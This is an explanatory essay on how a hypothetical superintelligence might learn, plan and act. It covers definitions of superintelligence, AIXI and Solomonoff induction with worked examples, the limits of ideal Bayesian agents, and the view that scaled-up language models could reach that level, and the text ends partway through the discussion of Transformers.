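# How a superintelligent system would learn, plan and act: the main views and the evidence

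## What superintelligence means, and the terms needed to discuss it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that outperforms humans, including large groups of experts, in virtually every field of human interest. The word now almost always refers to artificial intelligence, although in principle it also covers a biologically enhanced mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition excludes systems that are superhuman at only one task, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

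Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance is far beyond that of any member. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans do work that other animals cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, contrasts speed with numbers using the example of finding one fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times the normal speed would find it ten times sooner. Ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one, unless they found some clever way to divide the work. Collectives do well where a task splits into parts that can proceed at the same time, but communication between members adds overhead. Companies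 and universities are already collectives of this kind, but none meets Bostrom's threshold for superintelligence, which *Collective superintelligence*, an online encyclopedia entry by Leo and Pablo, gives as performance that vastly outstrips any current cognitive system across many very general domains.

Bostrom also thought that each form could eventually produce the other two. For example, a fast mind could spend its extra subjective years designing a better one. All three forms could then eventually achieve the same things, though they would differ in what they could do directly. This is an argument rather than a finding, and it assumes that all three could design a better mind. Speed might not help a mind that lacked the necessary idea.

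### A threshold stated in people and years

Bostrom's wording gives no way to tell whether a particular system qualifies. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, offers something closer to a test. It places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence far above that on the same continuum. A superintelligence must at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and finish perhaps ten times faster. Ten thousand experts would put in 100,000 working years over that decade, and the system would have to beat their result in about one year, in almost any field.

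The experts in this comparison have only the technology of 2010 because people can do more with better tools and textbooks. Without a fixed date, people with unlimited access to tools could match a superintelligence at any task by first inventing one and then giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues considered but rejected a higher bar, at which a large group of humans could add nothing to the system's performance. They also concede that a machine at expert level in a broad range of fields, but above it in none, would arguably be a kind of superintelligence, and they place it somewhere between their two definitions.

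Not everyone accepts a threshold of this kind. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* quotes this definition and notes that there is no generally agreed technical threshold. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to using human performance as the yardstick. It proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to a new task, because the possible skills are endless and nobody could test them one at a time. That seems a fair point about designing tests, but the definition in people and years is more useful for asking how a superintelligence would work, because it fixes how much work any proposed mechanism has to account for. Genewein and colleagues expect that real systems may be uneven, far above people at some tasks and still below them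 at others.

### Learning, planning and optimising

To explain how a system could do so much, we have to explain learning, planning and optimising, which people often don't distinguish in ordinary speech. Learning means improving from data. Planning means choosing an action based on its predicted consequences. Optimising means increasing a measured quantity.

A bicycle courier who is new to a city has ten parcels to deliver each morning. She is learning when, over her first weeks, she finds out which streets jam at nine o'clock and which doormen are slow, and her rides get shorter. She is planning when, before setting out, she pictures two or three routes, estimates when each would bring her home, and picks one. Her firm pays by the number of parcels delivered before noon, and she is optimising when she changes anything to raise that number.

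Researchers call the number of parcels her *reward*, a number that measures how well a learner has just done. Her *policy* is the rule that determines what she does next from what she observes, such as taking the alley when a van blocks the road. Her *world model* is her knowledge of the streets and the doormen, which she uses to predict what will follow from a turn. Her *value function* is her running estimate of the total reward still to come. At eleven o'clock, north of the river with four parcels left, she might estimate that she will probably deliver three more by noon. She needs this estimate to judge moves whose reward comes late, such as riding to the far suburb first, which brings no reward for forty minutes but may still be the best start to the morning. *Search* is comparing many possible routes before choosing one.

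A courier can plan without learning, or act without planning. With a perfect map she could plan well on her first day, before she had learned anything, and after a year she might ride entirely by habit. Learning and planning both involve optimising, since practice raises her delivery count over months and a good plan raises the predicted count for one morning. But optimising concerns only the count, so if the firm counts parcels left on doorsteps, a courier who leaves them in the rain scores as well as one who rings the bell.

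*Training* adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, to fit data or raise reward. A language model's training begins with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. *Reinforcement learning* is training that makes actions followed by higher reward more likely, much as a courier who makes good time through an alley becomes more likely to take it again. *Test-time compute* is the computation used after training on a particular problem, for example to produce a longer chain of reasoning or many attempts from which the system selects one. It is like the five minutes the courier spends studying a map before she leaves. *Distillation* can move some of that work back into training by teaching a network to give immediately the answer that a slower process reached, much as the courier no longer needs the map after planning routes through the same district fifty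 times.

Genewein and colleagues describe learning as search through possible models of the world and planning as search through possible futures. If search is central to intelligence, then more computing power allows more search and so more intelligence. They use this reasoning to connect search with the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which exploit computing power tend to beat methods built on human know-how. But they add that brute force fails in chess and nearly every other domain beyond toy problems.

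Two systems with the same computing power can differ enormously in what they achieve, because one may avoid much of the search that the other does. A courier with ten stops can visit them in 3,628,800 different orders, and a computer can check them all in a moment. Twenty stops allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. A machine that checked a billion a second would need some 77 years, and a machine a thousand times faster could handle only twenty-two stops in the same time. Yet the courier can plan a good route, though perhaps not the best one, over breakfast. She groups the parcels by district and drops any plan that crosses the river twice, so she never considers most of the orders. Genewein and colleagues credit shortcuts of this sort for the breakthroughs in AI: better starting assumptions, rules of thumb, simplified models, and learned value functions that judge a situation without playing it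 out to the end.

### What more computing power gives a digital system

Computing power still matters, and a digital system can use it in ways that a person cannot. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow with computing power.

Three of these are differences of degree. A machine takes in and puts out information faster than a person. Today's language models, for example, can read several books in seconds. It can also process information faster, by running steps more quickly in sequence or running more of them in parallel. And it can have a much larger working memory than a person, who holds four or five items in mind at once. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces that last figure from Bostrom's book, along with some comparisons of hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor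 of the time ran at two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, while optical signals between processors travel at the speed of light, 300 million metres a second. Bostrom infers that anything the brain does in under a second takes not much more than a hundred sequential steps, so it must do a great deal in parallel. However, these ratios compare components, and a large model may need billions of operations for one step of anything like thought, so hardware that runs ten million times faster than neurons does not make a mind faster by the same factor.

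The remaining three advantages are exact copying, moving between machines, and direct sharing of experience, none of which is possible for a biological brain. A digital system's program and memory are data, so an engineer can duplicate them without loss. The copy starts with everything the original had learned, whereas every human child has to start over. The system can also move to a better computer, because it will run on any that is powerful enough. In a survey of the advantages of digital minds, Kaj Sotala contrasts this with humans, who cannot drastically upgrade their brains. Identical copies can also pool what they learn. Each calculates how its parameters should change based on its own experience, and all of them apply the average change. Bostrom imagined a billion copies synchronising every hour.

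Swapping memories, however, requires a common internal format, so systems of different design could not simply do it. Genewein and colleagues point out that records of another's experience can also be a poor basis for learning to make decisions. A log may record that a rider turned left but not what she had noticed, so a system that trains on it may link the turn to the wrong cause. The brain may even have some advantages. Analog computation could in principle use less energy than digital computation. Genewein and colleagues also relay Neil Lawrence's argument that humans can think far more than they can communicate, so they have to compress the world into abstractions and deep internal models, while a machine without that bottleneck might never need to form them. Models that train on human text do pick up human abstractions, but nobody knows yet whether that is enough. Faster computing also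 does not speed up experiments that have to run in the physical world because no simulation is precise enough to replace them.

### Reasoning from below and from above

No superintelligence exists to study, so researchers have to infer what one would be like. Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One is to start from today's systems and extrapolate their trends. The other is to start from the theoretical limit, which they take to be AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. No computer can run AIXI, but by definition it has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, a measure of average performance over all computable tasks.

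When we extrapolate upward from existing systems, errors compound. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, or ten-billion-fold over a decade. If the true rate were fivefold, the growth over a decade would be about ten-million-fold, a thousand times smaller. Extrapolation also assumes that later systems will resemble earlier ones, and they warn that this may not be true. Reasoning downward from a mathematical bound avoids that assumption, since the bound holds for every design, but it may lie so far above anything buildable that we can learn little from it about real machines. Existing programs like AlphaGo are a third kind of evidence. Researchers can study how they work, though what is true of a system that only plays Go may not be true of a general one.

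There are five main views of how a superintelligence would work. The first and most theoretical is that it would approximate an ideal planner, which weighs every hypothesis about its world by the evidence and takes the action with the best expected result. The second is that it would be a scaled-up version of today's language models. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, comes close to this view. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reports him as saying that the remaining gaps are no longer in intelligence but in "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". The third view is that a superintelligence would rely on search and its own experience, like the game programs that have surpassed human champions by playing against themselves. The fourth is that current methods still lack some necessary principle. Yuan and Chua (2026), in *Situation Perception*, for example,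 believe it is the capacity to build, revise and act within internal simulations of possible worlds. The fifth, which Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) propose for AGI in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, is that the necessary capacities belong to societies of agents and exceed those of any single model.

These views can be combined. Genewein and colleagues say the same of their four routes to superintelligence (scaling, new paradigms, groups of agents and self-improvement), and progress on one may speed up the others. A single system could use a scaled-up language model as its world model, plan by running a search procedure on top of it, train further on its own results, include a component that nobody has invented yet, and run as a million copies in parallel. Much of the disagreement is about which of these parts are necessary.

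## The view that it would approximate an ideal Bayesian planner

Marcus Hutter, Shane Legg and their co-authors hold that AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000, is the upper limit of intelligence. Its hypotheses are all the worlds that a computer program can describe. They claim that a superintelligence, however engineers built it, would behave more like AIXI as it improved.

The case needs few assumptions. The main one is that a computer with enough memory and time could simulate any physical process. This is a widely accepted conjecture, although the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may involve physics that no computer could simulate. If the conjecture is right, every situation an agent could face corresponds to some program, including situations full of other people with plans of their own, so an agent that considers all programs will never meet a world it has left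 out. Standard machine learning methods assume much more, for example that the rules of the world stay fixed, or that the present state contains everything relevant about the past. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, add that AIXI's other ingredients, Bayes' rule and a preference for simple programs, also follow from first principles.

### From Bayes' rule to AIXI

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise beliefs in the light of evidence. The agent starts with a list of hypotheses and gives each one a weight, which is its probability before any evidence comes in. After an observation, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability which that hypothesis gave to what happened, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to one again. In symbols:

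$$w(\nu \mid e) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(e)$$

Here $\nu$ (nu) is a hypothesis, $w(\nu)$ is its weight, $e$ is the observation, and $\nu(e)$ is the probability of that observation under the hypothesis. The weighted average of these probabilities across all hypotheses is $\xi$ (xi). A hypothesis's weight doubles if it gave the observation twice the average probability, and drops permanently to zero if it ruled the observation out. The agent also uses $\xi$ to forecast what comes next, so it never has to settle on a single hypothesis.

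Bayes' rule doesn't specify which hypotheses to consider or how much weight to give each one at the start. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, answered both questions in the 1960s, using computer programs as the hypotheses. In the version for agents, each program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs what the agent would then perceive. For example, a program for the courier's city would output the sight of a traffic jam if she turned into the station road at nine o'clock.

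Solomonoff gave a program of $\ell$ bits the starting weight $2^{-\ell}$, so every additional bit halves the weight. This is the chance of producing the program by flipping a coin for each bit. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding one. There are infinitely many programs, and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to one, so the weights must eventually shrink. Solomonoff made them shrink with length, which gives the old advice to prefer simple explanations a numerical form. But every program starts with some weight, so a long one can still overtake shorter ones that predict badly. Researchers call this method of prediction *Solomonoff induction*. An object's *Kolmogorov complexity*, written $K$, is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

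Solomonoff's predictor only watches. Hutter added actions and rewards. At each step AIXI acts and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It chooses its action at step $t$ by this formula:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The letter $p$ stands for a program and $\ell(p)$ for its length in bits. $U$ is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, and choosing one amounts to choosing a programming language. The last sum includes only programs that would print exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ if the agent took the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. These percepts start at the agent's first step, so the sum excludes any program that gets the past wrong, which is how the formula applies Bayes' rule. The bracket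 adds up the rewards $r$ from the current step to step $m$, the last of the agent's life. Further left, each $\sum$ averages over the percepts that might come next, and each $\max$ picks the best action at that point. They alternate because the agent will see each percept before choosing its next action. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best action itself instead of its value. The weights no longer add up to one, but rescaling them would multiply the value of every plan by the same number, so the best plan would stay the same.

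AIXI therefore maximises expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Reward is only one way to measure how good an outcome is. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces reward with a utility function, which can be any continuous function that gives a number to a whole history of actions and observations. Continuous roughly means that events in the very distant future can change the number only slightly. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent's prize grew the longer it waited before pressing a button, and it got nothing if it never pressed, it would always do better by waiting one more day.

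### A worked example

Suppose that only three programs could describe the world, and that they are 3, 5 and 6 bits long. Their starting weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/64. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11, so the agent begins about 73% sure of the shortest program. Then it sees something that the 3-bit program ruled out and the other two predicted. The 5-bit program is still twice as likely as the 6-bit program, so their probabilities are now 2/3 and 1/3.

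The agent can pull one of two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 if the 5-bit program is true, and the right lever gives a reward of 3 if the 6-bit program is true. Each gives nothing otherwise. The expected reward is 2/3 × 1 = 0.67 for the left lever and 1/3 × 3 = 1.0 for the right, so AIXI pulls the right lever, although it will probably get nothing. An agent that picked the most likely program and acted as if it were true would pull the left lever.

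Most reinforcement learners need a separate rule to make them explore, such as acting at random now and then. AIXI's formula contains no such rule. Suppose that the agent may pull only one lever, once, but can first open a panel that shows which program is true. If it opens the panel, there is a 2/3 chance that it will then pull the left lever and collect 1, and a 1/3 chance that it will pull the right lever and collect 3, for an average of 1.67. That is 0.67 more than it expects from pulling the right lever straight away, so AIXI opens the panel whenever doing so reduces its reward by less than 0.67. If earlier evidence had already put the 5-bit program at 99%, opening the panel would raise its expected reward by only 0.03. AIXI therefore explores only where it expects the information to be useful, and stops once it is sure enough. Genewein and colleagues contrast this with methods that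 give a learner extra reward for novelty.

### How much it can learn from little data

Solomonoff's predictor can also make only a limited number of mistakes. Suppose a program of $K$ bits generates an endless string of zeros and ones, and the predictor must guess each symbol before it appears. We can measure its mistakes with *log loss*, a penalty in bits based on the probability it gave to the symbol that appeared. A probability of 1 gives a penalty of 0 bits, 1/2 gives 1 bit, and 1/4 gives 2 bits.

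The true program starts with the weight $2^{-K}$ and predicts the whole string perfectly, so the mixture of all programs gives the string a probability of at least $2^{-K}$, however long it gets. The total log loss therefore never exceeds $K$ bits. Each wrong guess adds at least 1 bit to the loss, because the predictor must have given the right symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, so the predictor makes at most $K$ wrong guesses. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives this bound for such strings. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar ceiling on the total prediction loss in worlds that involve chance, proportional to $\log(1/w)$, where $w$ is the starting weight of the true hypothesis.

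If a rule can be written in 250 characters, or 2,000 bits, Solomonoff's predictor will make at most 2,000 mistakes on data that follow it, even if the data run to a billion symbols. This limit holds even though the predictor considers every possible program. According to Genewein and colleagues, no other predictor makes fewer mistakes on average over all computable worlds. If so, the theory also limits how much a superintelligence could infer from scant evidence, no matter how fast its hardware was.

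However, the bound does not limit when the mistakes occur. They could be spread over a century, and in some worlds a single mistake would be fatal. The bound also covers only what the agent observes. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own actions, but generally not the rewards of actions it never takes.

### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define a measure of intelligence, which they published in 2007:

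$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V_\nu^{\pi}$$

The policy under test is $\pi$, and its score is $\Upsilon$ (upsilon). The sum runs over all computable environments $\nu$, each with its own rule for giving rewards. $V_\nu^{\pi}$ is the policy's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, usually with later rewards counting for less. $K(\nu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so each additional bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight. A program that plays only Go would earn nearly the maximum reward in a few environments and very little in the rest.

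No agent can score higher than AIXI, because Hutter defined AIXI as the policy that maximises this same weighted average. AIXI is optimal in exactly this sense, but another agent can still beat it in a particular world. In the lever example, if the 5-bit program is the true one, an agent that always pulls the left lever gets 1 and AIXI gets 0. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly argues that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by universal AI, because a system that starts out with knowledge of Earth will drive better here.

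Genewein and colleagues reply that this is the wrong comparison because AIXI is a learning algorithm. They say it should be compared with an untrained system, or first be shown all the data the trained system learned from. Even then, they concede, a specialised algorithm may beat it on a narrow set of tests. AIXI is certain to win only as the set of tests broadens towards all computable tasks. It therefore ranks highest on this scale by definition, and whether it deserves that rank depends on whether this weighted average is a good measure of intelligence.

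### A planner that no computer can run

To apply AIXI's formula, a computer would have to know which programs print the right percepts, but Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell whether a program will finish or run forever. A different design would not solve the problem, because no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. If one could, somebody could write a short program that runs the predictor and prints the opposite of each forecast, so every forecast about that program's output would be wrong.

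A computer can still approximate some of these quantities. It can estimate Solomonoff's mixture by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding up the weights of those that have matched the data so far. The estimate rises towards the true value, but there is no way to compute how far below it the estimate still is. AIXI's choices are harder to approximate because they depend on comparing estimates that keep changing. Meulemans and colleagues note that no computation converges on these choices even in the limit, although one does for a version of AIXI that accepts an almost-best action.

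In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published Monte Carlo AIXI, a program that runs on an ordinary computer. It considers a family of models that predict the next percept from the most recent ones, rather than all programs, and it samples some futures at random rather than considering them all. It had some success at simple games, including a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze. Fifteen years later, Genewein and colleagues still describe algorithms of this type as impractical, and they accept that progress in modern AI has not mainly come from universal AI theory. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. With only two possible actions and two possible percepts, there are about a trillion different futures twenty steps ahead, and there are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits to try as programs. An approximate planner also tends to pick actions whose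 value it has overestimated, a problem that AIXI does not have.

Defenders of AIXI reply that an ideal can be useful without showing how to build a system. Genewein and colleagues compare it with thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately yield a design for a combustion engine. This seems right, but it weakens AIXI as an account of how a superintelligence would work. A system could match AIXI's results without doing anything like AIXI's calculations, and the theorists themselves have found examples.

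Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023. Instead of planning its whole life in advance, as AIXI does, it keeps hypotheses about its own policy and uses them to predict its later behaviour. It then picks the action that would be best if that prediction were correct, which takes only one step of planning. As it records more of the small improvements this produces, it learns to expect more of them, and under some further assumptions its behaviour converges to AIXI's. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes AIQI, an agent that has no model of the environment. It uses induction to directly predict the total reward over the next several steps, rounded down to one of a fixed number of levels. Large neural networks that predict text may also approximate a universal predictor. So even if the ideal behaviour is known, it is an open question which mechanism would approximate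 it.

### The choice of programming language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. A rule that takes six bits in one language might take six hundred in another, which would change its weight. This matters little for prediction. Any universal language can run another's programs through a translator, so switching languages adds at most the translator's length to a program and at most a constant to the limit on mistakes. Leike and Hutter showed that this guarantee does not extend to an agent that acts.

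They proved this with a *dogmatic prior*. The proof takes any computable policy, such as sitting still, and constructs a language in which a very short program describes a trap. The trap is a world that behaves normally while the agent sits still but gives it zero reward for ever once it moves. While the agent sits still, the trap makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture of programs, so no observation can count against it. The agent could find out whether the trap is real only by moving, and it expects to lose its future reward if it does.

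Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the designer of the language makes the agent assign the trap a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.05. The agent is then about 95% sure of the trap, and remains so for as long as it sits still. Its expected reward from moving is at most 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048, even if it assumes that everything would go perfectly without the trap. An agent that expects more than 0.05 from sitting still will therefore never move, even in a world where moving would bring it a reward of 1. With a smaller $\varepsilon$, it would sit still for even less reward.

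Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI's Legg-Hutter score can fall arbitrarily close to the minimum if AIXI uses one language and the examiner another, while any computable policy can come arbitrarily close to the maximum under a suitable choice of language. They also proved that every policy is *Pareto optimal* over all computable environments, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* reports Pareto optimality as one of Hutter's results about universal AI, but even a policy of doing nothing has this property, so it doesn't set AIXI apart.

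AIXI's exploration, which I described above as automatic, depends on its prior. It explores only when it expects to gain from doing so, and a bad prior, such as the dogmatic one, can lead it to expect no gain.

Leike and Hutter mention two remedies: an extra component that makes the agent explore, and a bias towards optimistic hypotheses. A third is *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts for a while as if it were true. All three add a separate rule for exploration, and so give up the idea that the agent doesn't need one.

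One defence of AIXI is that the languages in these proofs are contrived. Leike and Hutter say so about a related construction, in which every action looks equally good to the agent because no program is shorter than the agent's whole lifetime. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the practical remedy may be to gather as much data as possible from interesting sources and train on it. That would probably help against dogma, because an agent that took such records as its own history would find cases in which moving did no harm. But someone could build the same trap around an action missing from the data. Leike and Hutter saw no natural choice of language, and they concluded that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but only relative to the machine chosen for it.

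### An agent outside its own world

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and nothing that happens in the game can change how the player thinks. But a real machine runs on a physical computer, which a fall could damage or an engineer could alter. AIXI can represent the possibility that its percepts will stop, but not the possibility that an event might change the rule it uses to choose actions.

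AIXI's hypotheses cover only worlds that a computer could at least approximate from below, and the behaviour of AIXI and other agents of its kind is too hard to compute to be part of any such world. When two AIXI agents meet, neither agent's hypotheses include a correct description of the other, so the guarantee that it will learn to predict its surroundings no longer applies. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that agents inside their world must solve several problems, including self-reference, that differ in kind from approximating Bayes' rule.

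An obvious fix is to have the agent predict its own actions and percepts as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call this *joint AIXI*, and they found that it can fail even in a very simple world where each percept copies the agent's last action. For certain irregular sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes permanently confident that the next percept will be a copy. Their proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and they do not know whether joint AIXI would ever pick such a sequence itself. A standard rescaling of the probabilities lets the predictor learn any deterministic world, but whether it can also learn worlds that involve chance remains an open question.

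Wyeth and Hutter prefer a repair that uses *reflective oracles*. Two agents that each try to simulate the other will never finish, because each simulation contains another simulation. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that avoids this regress by answering questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even when the program itself consults the oracle. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether the program is more likely to print heads or tails, then print the other. Any fixed answer would be false, so the oracle answers at random, with equal chances. The program then prints heads exactly half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

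In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues used such an oracle to construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best replies of agents who are uncertain which strategies in the set they face. Agents from this set can therefore give each other's true behaviour some probability from the start. If they use Thompson sampling, they come arbitrarily close to playing their best replies to one another, even when they haven't been told the rules of the game. An ordinary computer can approach a suitable oracle in the limit, which is a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI.

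Meulemans and colleagues went further and merged the agent with its surroundings into one "universe", whose history includes the agent's own actions. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent facing an identical copy of itself will betray if it regards its choice as independent of the copy's. The agent of Meulemans and colleagues expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. Solomonoff's weights favour this expectation, because a universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents. This way of making decisions is contested, and the more orthodox theory counts only what an action causes.

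These repairs allow an ideal agent to reason about itself and its peers, but they still assume unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter call this the main limitation of the oracle-based approach, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat its own improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself, starts from the problem of self-improvement. A physical machine also has to decide which calculations are worth their time and energy, which an agent with unlimited computing power never has to do.

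### Whether all computable worlds matter

The Legg-Hutter score averages over all computable environments, with most of the weight on very simple ones, whereas a superintelligence on Earth would have to deal with only one world. An environment that prints the same symbol forever counts for far more than one with weather, trade and people, yet success in such a simple environment may have little to do with intelligence.

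We could restrict the average to tasks that people care about now or may care about later. Genewein and colleagues consider this, but a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees and require strong assumptions about which tasks to include. For prediction, at least, the restriction may be unnecessary. Suppose that the program for our world is a million bits long. Its initial weight is $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, but by the argument about log loss, this low weight adds at most a million bits to the predictor's total loss. That is 125 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. Given enough varied observations, the strange worlds stop affecting the agent's forecasts of what it will see, though a dogmatic prior could still keep it from ever trying the right action.

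This helps an agent that can run every program, but no real machine can start with all of them. A superintelligence that someone could build would need to start with expectations that already suit our world. Genewein and colleagues suggest that engineers might supply these expectations by training a large model on as much interesting data as they can collect. What the model learned would then replace Solomonoff's weights.

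## The view that it would be today's language models, scaled up

The second view also starts from the idea that a large model's training could stand in for Solomonoff's weights. Developers already train language models in two stages, pretraining on text and then reinforcement learning, and the finished model uses test-time compute on each problem. On this view, a superintelligence would come from the same three steps with more data, larger networks and more computing power, and no new principle would be needed.

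As mentioned earlier, Alexandr Wang of Meta comes close to this position. Genewein and colleagues are more guarded, and treat scaling as only one of several routes. They think the present pace could last until at least the end of the decade, but that current methods could equally well reach their limits by then. Their examples of what AI can already do include several hundred mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI, many with proofs that a computer can check. Such results are a good reason to take the view seriously, though mathematics is unusually easy to check by machine.

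### Predicting text by modelling its source

In pretraining, a network receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). The training program then adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

Suppose a restaurant bill lists 14.50, 9.00 and 23.25, followed by the word "total". A network that added the three numbers could give 46.75 a probability close to one, while a network that knew only which digits are common on bills would give it a tiny probability. Memorising old bills would not help much, because most new ones are different, so training favours parameters that carry out the addition. The same reasoning applies wherever a text depends on something outside it, such as a patient's illness or the position on a chessboard.

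Researchers have found networks that learned to model the source of their training data. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board, which it had never been shown. But training encourages this only where a model of the source predicts better than a simpler pattern. Training raises the probability of the correct token regardless of how the network arrived at it, and much text can be predicted from familiar phrases.

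### Log loss as compression

A language model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it well. If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their total log loss is 6 bits. A method called arithmetic coding can store them in about 6 bits, because it uses fewer bits for likelier tokens. Anyone with an identical copy of the model can compute the same probabilities and decode the message. A file's total log loss is therefore almost exactly its compressed length, so training a model to minimise log loss also minimises the length of the compressed file.

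Researchers can use this equivalence to test whether a network has learned anything beyond the patterns of written English. Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only on text, to compress pictures and recorded speech. They report that it reduced the pictures to 48.0% of their original size and the speech to 21.0%. The standard formats, PNG for pictures and FLAC for speech, reduced them to 61.7% and 30.3%.

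These figures leave out the size of the network itself. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and the researchers used it to compress one gigabyte. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) looked for networks small enough to compete with standard compression tools when the network's size is counted. Networks of up to 20 million parameters could beat those tools, but only on kinds of data they had been trained on. Nobody yet knows at what size, between 20 million parameters and the larger models' billions, networks become able to compress unfamiliar kinds of data.

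Compression also does not prove that a network reasons as Solomonoff's predictor does. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that any good predictor will exploit visible regularities. We would therefore expect a low log loss whether or not the network weighted programs by their length.

### How a network with fixed parameters can learn

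A trained language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, even though its parameters no longer change. A bag of coins helps explain how. Suppose half the coins land heads 80% of the time and the other half land heads 20% of the time. Each training sequence records the flips of one coin drawn from the bag, without a label saying which kind it was.

Before the first flip, the best forecast for heads is 50%. After one head, the first kind of coin is four times as likely as the second, and the best forecast rises to 68%. After two heads it is 76%, and after three 79%. Among training sequences that begin with three heads, 79% continue with a fourth, and no other forecast gives a lower average log loss. A network that minimises log loss must therefore produce these numbers, which are the same ones Bayes' rule gives. The network's internal activity changes as it reads the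 sequence, but its parameters stay the same.

The same argument covers any mixture of tasks. If task $\nu$ makes up a share $w(\nu)$ of the training data, the best possible network predicts with the weighted average $\xi$ from the previous section and updates each task's weight as it reads. Researchers call this *meta-learning*, because training over many tasks produces a procedure for learning each one. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the result as amortised Bayesian prediction, meaning that training does the demanding calculation in advance and the network later produces the answer in a single pass.

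The argument assumes that the network is large enough to represent the ideal predictor and that training finds it. In small experiments, both assumptions come close to holding. Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues trained networks on coin flips. The networks' forecasts matched the exact Bayesian ones, and their internal states corresponded to counts of heads and tails. Other networks learned to follow a source whose bias changed without warning, and their forecasts stopped reflecting the old bias soon after each change. But Fabian Falck and colleagues found that the large language models they tested systematically violated a property that a Bayesian learner must have in such settings, which is roughly that its forecasts should not be expected to drift before new evidence arrives.

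The design of current networks does not settle the question either. Nearly all large language models are Transformers, which use an operation called attention to compare the current token with earlier ones and take a weighted average of the information they contain. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, set out assumptions under which this average is exactly a Bayesian one, but it is not known whether trained models meet them.

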